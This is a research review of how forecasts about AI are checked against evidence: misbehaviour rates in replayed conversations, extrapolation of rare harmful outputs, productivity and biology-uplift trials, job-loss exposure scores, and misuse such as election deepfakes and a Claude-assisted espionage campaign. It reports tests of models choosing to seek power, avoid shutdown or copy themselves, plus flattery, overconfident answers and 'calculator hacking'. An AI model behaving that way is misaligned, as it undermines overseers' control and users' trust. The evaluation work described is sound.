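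Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for misbehaviour of any kind. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but cannot tell which is right. Replaying WildChat conversations may reveal something about serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts.

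Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may judge other OpenAI models leniently. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. They had no observed rates for other developers' models, so nobody has checked the forecasts for those models against their behaviour in use.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour in their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations, and they calculate that the audit would have found any more common than about 3 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for this assumption is one retrospective detection, of calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1. A new kind of misbehaviour just below the threshold could still occur nearly 30,000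 times in a billion responses.

For known faults, OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations. The chance that this failure appears at least once in a million simulated conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10 per cent. Yet in a billion real conversations, the developer should expect 100 such failures. It would have to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one.

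An evaluator can learn more by asking each question many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a model's answer to it shows a given behaviour. If a model complies with a harmful request 10 times in 10,000 and refuses the rest of the time, the elicitation probability of compliance is 0.001. An evaluator who asks only once will almost certainly record a refusal.

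Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set of queries from the highest ones in a small set. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. At the top end, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the small set. Among n queries, about one should score above the level that a share of 1/n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives that level, Q:

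Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q)). For example, if a is −8 and b is −22.4, the most dangerous of 1,000 queries should succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 2 per cent of the time. An evaluator who had seen only the first 1,000 queries could forecast one about 20 times as dangerous as any of them.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow one of them, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail produces such a line. They give reasons for this assumption, but its main support is that the line often fitted their data.

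### How well the extrapolation worked

The main test concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how likely the most dangerous of 90,000 queries was to elicit such information, and 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very inaccurate. Their method fitted a straight line to only the highest scores. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the probability 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line method.

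In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. A model can express the same information in many ways, so this probability understates the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term. The forecasts were more accurate in that experiment, although the larger set contained at most 10,000 queries.

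They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, using multiple-choice questions and about 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model may act differently when it has real tools than it does on a questionnaire.

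Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature near the surface and extrapolating to the depths. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and the method could fail for a similar reason. If none of the tested queries touches a hidden weakness in the model, the ten highest scores will not reflect it. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries will be of the same kind as the tested ones, but attackers learn from their failures. Their larger query sets were also test sets rather than traffic from a released model.

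An accurate forecast for the most dangerous query may not capture the total risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues call this aggregate risk and forecast it separately, by combining the tail estimate with the probabilities they measured.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of answers needed to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a query. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. For example, if the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 20 per cent of the time and the original gives it 0.01 per cent of the time, each such answer counts as 1/2,000 of a case. If 100 of 500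 samples contain it, the estimate is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95 per cent chance of seeing no such answer.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining deployment simulation with a correction of this kind, by sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong. This could extend the forecasts to rarer failures, but not to failures that arise only when a new model has abilities that no earlier conversation required.

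### Who checked the forecasts, and what a rate leaves out

OpenAI made the deployment forecasts, chose the grader, measured the outcomes and decided which corrections to make. Public registration lets outsiders see what the company forecast and when, but they cannot see the conversations used to measure the outcomes. No outside team appears to have published a replication. Evaluators embedded in the company could do a useful part of one by drawing and grading their own random sample of the conversations.

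An independent check would show whether the rates were right, but the rates don't measure harm. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator about ten times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm, though the unsafe help is far worse. The number of bad answers can also rise while the rate falls. If a new model misbehaves half as often but people use it three times as much, the number of bad answers rises by half.

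Measuring the rate of a diffuse harm is still an advance, because it can reveal a fault that no single user would notice. GPT-5.4 presented uncertain information as certain in about 247 of every 100,000 responses, or nearly 2.5 million per billion. Nobody knows how many of those answers led someone to make a worse decision. The list of categories also leaves out other diffuse harms, including general flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

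Delayed harm is harder to detect with this method. The grader checks only the latest answer for faults, so it can flag a reply that encourages emotional dependence but cannot detect whether the user has been receiving such replies every night for months. OpenAI also stopped measuring 21 days after GPT-5.4's release, before anyone could have used the model for months.

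## Forecasts tested by controlled trials and expert panels

The best check on a forecast of what people will achieve with AI is a controlled trial, in which researchers decide at random who can use AI or when they can use it. In two such trials, researchers collected experts' forecasts before the results were known.

### Experienced programmers with early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then allowed or forbade AI on each task by simulated coin toss. Fixing the tasks beforehand matters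 because AI can increase the number of lines of code without increasing the amount of work done.

The programmers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. Becker and colleagues also paid outside experts for accurate forecasts, and 34 economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent and 54 machine-learning experts a cut of 38 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. They took 1.6 times as long as the programmers had forecast and between 1.9 and 2 times as long as the experts had. A forecast that AI would make no difference would have been off by a factor of 1.2.

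The programmers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, both with AI and without it. They misjudged only the effect of AI, and even after the study they believed it had saved them 20 per cent of their time. A company that surveyed these programmers to assess its AI tools would have reported a benefit that did not exist.

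Screen recordings show that with AI the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found that AI slowed programmers more on tasks they knew well, where it presumably had less to add. They warn against generalising to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. Two earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found time savings of 21 and 56 per cent, so the experts had some reason for optimism.

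### A follow-up with too few willing participants

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. METR (2026) reports results for 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study, on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new recruits took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

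METR believes the true savings were probably larger than those it measured. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 20 hours out of 100. If she holds back three of the four tasks where AI helps, the trial would cover 70 hours of work and measure a saving of 5 hours, which is 7 per cent instead of 20.

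*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) calculates a speedup of 20 per cent after adjusting for the missing tasks and programmers, compared with about 6 per cent before adjustment. It uses assumptions that favour a high speedup, to show how much selection could hide, so 20 per cent is not a best estimate.

Other methods need no comparison group but have their own weaknesses. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used language models to estimate how long engineers' work would have taken without AI. It treats the estimated time savings as an upper bound,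 because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something different.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers worry that AI could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks representing the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

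Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the interval includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit.

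The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had asked 77 forecasters what the trial would find. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives each group's median forecast of the share of novices who would complete the core tasks. The table adds the figures that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial.

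| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

All these forecasts were too high. If 27 per cent of the AI group had finished, that would have been 21 people instead of four. The superforecasters came closest to both actual percentages, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists.

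The ranking changes if the forecasts are scored on the effect of AI, which is what an impact assessment needs. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The observed figure was 0.8, so the virologists were closer. They overestimated how well novices would do in general more than they overestimated how much AI would help. But the groups were small, and the trial was too imprecise to rule out a doubling, so it is not clear who understood the effect best.

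In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of the findings of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well, but forecasters tended to overestimate them. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

### From written tests to real danger

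Models do much better on written tests than the laboratory trial would suggest. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. Novices with AI scored 28 per cent, so novices may fail to draw on much of a model's ability even before they enter a laboratory. AI can still help them a good deal with computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

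Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often cannot recognise a wrong answer and do not know what to ask next. Only one task had enough successes to compare, and participants who used the models more did no better at it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

An assessor who infers danger from a written test must therefore also forecast whether novices will get a correct answer from the model, recognise it and carry it out. The test score provides no evidence on any of these. A high score is still a good reason to add safeguards, since a false alarm is far less serious than an attack, but it is a poor estimate of how many people could do harm.

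The trial cannot show that newer models are safe. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right planning choices, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had entered the laboratory with a workable plan. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work may have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count. Bad advice from the models therefore contributed to the poor results, and Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

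The trial's result does not contradict Anthropic's decision to treat Fable 5.1 as able to help novices, because that model was released more than a year after the trial. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. However, they gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

A developer can commission a trial before release, when the result can still affect the decision to release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers recruited 527 red teams of non-experts to compare a pre-release frontier model with ordinary internet access. (A red team tests a system by trying to misuse it.) Such a trial avoids applying old results to a new model, but finding and vetting that many people takes time.

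### Forecasts of what AI can do

In these trials, forecasters overestimated how well people using AI would perform. Forecasts of what AI could do by itself were more often too low than too high.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields to forecast 172 outcomes in areas including AI progress, climate technology and nuclear weapons. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 questions resolved by 2025. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

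| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters here, the reverse of the biology trial's result. But these four outcomes all depended on rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group was simply pessimistic about technology, since both underestimated the price of green hydrogen and overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

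Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend prediction. An assessor who pays for expert forecasts should therefore ask for several and compare their median with a forecast that extends the current trend.

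FRI now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that disagreement between experts accounts for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Reporting only the median can therefore leave out a wide range of opinion.

One of the panel's forecasts soon proved too low. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes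 a later survey that collected near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Those forecasts will provide another check on whether the panel has adjusted.

### Why a correct capability forecast is not enough

Suppose an assessor is forecasting how much time AI will save a company's programmers next year. She expects that AI can handle 14 per cent of their work and will halve the time that work takes, so she forecasts a saving of 7 per cent. If she is right about the halving but AI can handle 33 per cent of the work, the saving is 16.5 per cent, about 2.4 times her forecast.

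Now suppose she correctly forecasts 33 per cent, but the programmers spend as much time checking the AI's work as they save by using it. They then save no time overall, and her forecast of a 16.5 per cent saving is further off than the one she based on the wrong capability figure, because that figure was too low and would have partly cancelled her error about usefulness.

The gap is wider when the impact is a rare disaster. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely humans were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent before they learned the result of the biology trial and 0.2 per cent afterwards. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would put the risk at 0.7 per cent. They evidently thought an outbreak depends on much besides laboratory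 skill.

In FRI's 2022 study, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks to humanity. A good record on short-term questions therefore does not show whose estimates of those risks to trust.

### The limits of a trial

Random assignment avoids the problem that made the effect of Brexit hard to estimate. If a coin toss decides which tasks allow AI, the two sets of tasks should differ only by chance and in the use of AI, so a large enough difference in completion time can be attributed to AI. But the result applies only to the people, tools and period studied.

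A small trial also leaves out what happens when everyone uses the technology. If AI makes all programmers faster, companies may order more software, cut prices or hire fewer people, and a comparison of tasks within a few projects would not detect these effects. People also adapt in ways that change what a trial should measure. Some programmers told METR that they now took on different kinds of tasks because they had AI agents.

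Detecting diffuse harm requires much larger trials than the biology trial, which had fewer than 80 people in each group. For the screening tool that lowers an applicant's chance of an interview from 10 to 9 per cent, researchers would need about 13,500 applicants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance.

Delayed harm is hard to test in a trial because it takes so long to appear. During Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, two new models came out, and the researchers gave the AI group access to both. A trial of whether AI erodes professional skills would have to run for years, with a comparison group willing to work without AI throughout. METR already has trouble finding programmers who will do so for half their tasks.

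## Forecasts of job loss and misuse compared with observation

Evaluators have to check forecasts of job loss against employment records, because no trial can withhold AI from half of a country's employers. Many of these forecasts start from an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.

### Building an exposure score

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 whole occupations. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as either fully automatable or not, then trained a classifier on those labels to produce the estimates. About 47 per cent of US employment was in the high-risk group. This was an estimate of what would become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs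 employers would actually automate, although many readers took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

*Behind the headline number* criticises the hand-marking as subjective. It also compares the scores with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018 and advises against relying on the scores to predict job loss.

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) scored tasks instead. Three of the four researchers worked for OpenAI. They used O*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 both labelled each task E1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, E2 if that would require extra software built on the model, and E0 otherwise.

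Each occupation then gets three scores. The lowest, α, is the share of its tasks labelled E1. The middle score, β, adds half the share labelled E2, and the highest, ζ, adds all of it. Core tasks count twice as much as supplementary ones. The table shows these scores for an invented insurance clerk.

| Task | Type | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to policyholders | Core | E1 | 2/8 |
| Check claims against company records | Core | E2 | 2/8 |
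| Inspect damaged property | Core | E0 | 2/8 |
| Summarise files for managers | Supplementary | E1 | 1/8 |
| Store paper originals | Supplementary | E0 | 1/8 |

The clerk's α is 3/8, or 0.375. Adding half of the 2/8 for checking claims gives a β of 0.5, and adding all of it gives a ζ of 0.625.

The estimated share of US workers with more than half their tasks exposed depends heavily on the score used. Based on the human ratings, it is 3 per cent under α and 49 per cent under ζ. Eloundou and colleagues use β for the figure in their abstract, about 19 per cent.

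The scores do not measure how many hours AI would save. If inspections take 30 hours of the clerk's 40-hour week, the exposed tasks take at most 10 hours, and halving the time they take saves at most five. The insurer could then employ fewer clerks, handle more claims or inspect more carefully. Eloundou and colleagues therefore treat exposure as a sign of potential impact, and do not distinguish tasks that AI would take over from tasks where it would help. They do not predict when employers will adopt AI.

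### The gap for young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compared the β scores with the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They measured the change in employment from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to June 2026. Eloundou and colleagues first published the β scores in March 2023, so almost all of that period came afterwards.

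The exposure scores were of little use for forecasting employment among workers of all ages combined. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent overall. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed group therefore ended at 0.89 of its starting size and the rest at 1.10, a ratio of 0.81, which is the 19 per cent gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report.

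That gap does not measure the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. Out of every 1,000 young workers at these firms in 2022, about 570 were in the exposed group and 430 in the rest. By June 2026 the figures were about 507 and 473, a total of 980, so young people's employment at these firms fell by only 2 per cent. The gap also widens when a graduate takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one, because that lowers the first figure and raises the second.

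The exposure scores are a weak guide to any single occupation. Young workers' employment rose in about 60 per cent of the occupations in the least exposed fifth and about 30 per cent of those in the most exposed fifth. If both fifths contain the same number of occupations, predicting growth in the first and none in the second would have been right for about 65 per cent of them, compared with about 55 per cent for predicting no growth in either.

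The scores also did not identify beginners as the people at risk, because they do not distinguish workers in the same occupation by age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap for beginners in the employment data and first reported it in August 2025. Researchers who look through many groups will sometimes find a large gap by chance, but a chance gap probably would not keep growing. This one was 15 per cent in the data up to July 2025 and has since reached 19 per cent.

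The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more. If AI is the cause, the harm is diffuse, since applicants cannot identify jobs that firms never advertised.

### What people use AI for

Exposure scores are judgements of what AI could do, whereas the Anthropic Economic Index records what people ask Claude to do and matches those requests to tasks in O*NET. It also separates conversations in which people hand a task over to Claude from those in which they work on it together.

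Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by the share of conversations in which people handed the task over to the model. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by 9.8 percentage points less (standard error 1.8). Working with the model had no significant association with young people's employment and a small positive association with employment of workers over 40.

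This is better evidence than any exposure score of how AI might be replacing beginners, but it is not a forecast. Anthropic collected the data only from users of its own models, and only from 2025 onwards, when the gap had already opened. Some firms may also have given tasks to Claude because they had already stopped hiring juniors for other reasons.

### Remote work and education

Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. He suspects remote work is the cause, since new staff learn from colleagues, which is harder at a distance. The article also describes a New York Fed analysis that found companies less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely.

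Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The broken ladder*, tested both AI exposure and remote work as explanations for the fall in the junior share of new hires. When they tested each separately, a rise of two standard deviations in either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in that share by 2025. When they included both in the same equation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI exposure shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

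The effects of AI exposure and remote work are hard to separate because most jobs that AI can help with are desk jobs that people can do at home. The evidence has to come from exceptions, such as family therapists, who can work remotely but have low AI exposure, and bank tellers, who have high exposure but can't work remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations even where remote work was impractical. When they tried to reproduce Lambert and Schindler's method with their own payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

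The table shows their estimates, in percentage points, of how much less young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. These estimates cover firms with records back to 2018, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

| Adjusted for | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
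| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education weakens the result far more than adjusting for remote work does. With all three adjustments, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −19 to +3, which includes both the full effect and no effect. Adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect, if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the education adjustment as the ends of a range, and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

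The payroll sample is another reason for doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in a large census survey, with an interval that includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration.

Studies elsewhere are just as mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews research from 110 economies in which advertised vacancies fell in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. In Germany, a study that allowed for remote work and the recession found a negative but statistically insignificant link between exposure and young people's employment.

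Comparing firms that adopt AI with other firms comes closer to a causal test. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that adopters hired fewer early-career software engineers, while departures did not increase. The engineers they did not hire may have found work at smaller firms, so the result does not measure the effect on the whole economy.

Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026 how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. The managers expected to hire fewer beginners and fewer experienced staff, with the larger drop among beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would expect to increase their hiring of experienced staff. By mid-2028, anyone with the firms' staffing records could see whether hiring had fallen as the managers expected, but not whether AI was the reason.

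### The graduates of 2026

Before the summer of 2026, Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, said that graduates "could see the highest unemployment rate among them in years". Fairlie and Wu (2026) quote him in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* and report the outcome, using a monthly US government survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education.

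Unemployment among recent graduates averaged 7.3 per cent over June, July and August, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;* That was higher than in 2025 but within the range of 6.3 to 7.8 per cent that TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives for the summers since 2022. What Fink had warned could happen did not happen.

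Jacobs, in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted*, reports that unemployment among graduates aged 20 to 24 rose from 4.4 per cent in April to 9.3 per cent in August 2025. Part of that rise would have happened in any year, because graduate unemployment is nearly two points higher in summer, when a whole class starts looking for work at once, than in the rest of the year.

Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. Including them raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points but still showed no significant increase in 2026. They found some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

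Their result does not contradict the 19 per cent gap, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed in their data and is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. A survey that reached 1,000 young graduates each summer could also miss a real change, because their unemployment rate would have to increase by more than two percentage points from one year to the next for the rise to be statistically significant.

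### When a forecast harm does not appear

A harm can fall short of its forecast because the forecast was too large or too early, or because somebody prevented the harm, so such results don't by themselves show that the warnings were wrong. Suppose an assessor forecasts 1,000 cases of a certain fraud a year, and the police record 20 in the first year. The table shows how many cases would follow under each explanation.

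| Explanation | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast was too large | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The forecast was four years too early | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |
| A safeguard prevents most cases | 20 | 20 | 20 |

After one year, a forecast that was early, one that was exaggerated, and one whose predicted harm a safeguard prevented all look the same. More time will eventually show whether the forecast was only early, but it cannot show whether the forecast was exaggerated or the safeguard worked. To tell those two apart, an evaluator has to find a place where the safeguard does not apply and count the cases there.

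It is too early to check the most dramatic forecasts of job loss against observation. Jacobs reports that in May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that US unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years, that is, by 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. This suggests he misjudged the timing, but it does not show how large the effect will eventually be.

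### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

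Commentators have often called this episode a false alarm. A defender of the staged release could answer that holding the model back prevented the misuse. The table helps test that claim, because the model was soon available anyway. Two computer scientists published their own replica of the full model in August 2019, and from November anyone could download the original. No wave of machine-written propaganda followed in the next months, so withholding the model cannot be the main reason none appeared.

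The 2019 forecast overestimated the misuse of GPT-2 itself, since the model's text became incoherent after a few paragraphs and human writers were cheap. For language models in general, the forecast was right about what people would try to do but five years too early, and how much difference such misuse would make is still unproven. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year that had tried to use its models, some of them for the purposes it had listed in 2019. It also said that it had seen no sign of these operations gaining large audiences through AI.

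### The elections of 2024

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published that January, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and linked it to AI and the many elections due in that period. Later that month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

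Counts of AI-made misinformation in the 2024 elections were low. Meta's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined.

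Prevention partly explains why there were so few fakes. Within three weeks of the New Hampshire call, US regulators ruled that AI voices in unsolicited calls were illegal, and Meta says its image generator refused about 590,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But anyone Meta refused could have used a free image generator without such limits, so refusals alone cannot explain the small number.

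Kapoor and Narayanan offer a better explanation in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half of the 78 were not made to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, by editing a video or giving an old photograph a false caption, so lowering the cost further would not produce many more. On this account, the forecast was too high because forecasters misjudged what had been limiting propagandists.

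Like incident databases, these counts leave out whatever nobody noticed, which could include thousands of ordinary-looking comments written by a model.

### How long the reassurance lasted

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to foreign governments had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered them only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond existing tools. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in an espionage campaign it had detected two months earlier. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decisions.

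Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account. Anthropic also acknowledged that only a few of the attacks succeeded and that Claude sometimes invented login details. Even so, OpenAI's statement may well have been accurate about GPT-4 but a poor guide to what hackers could do with a newer model 19 months later.

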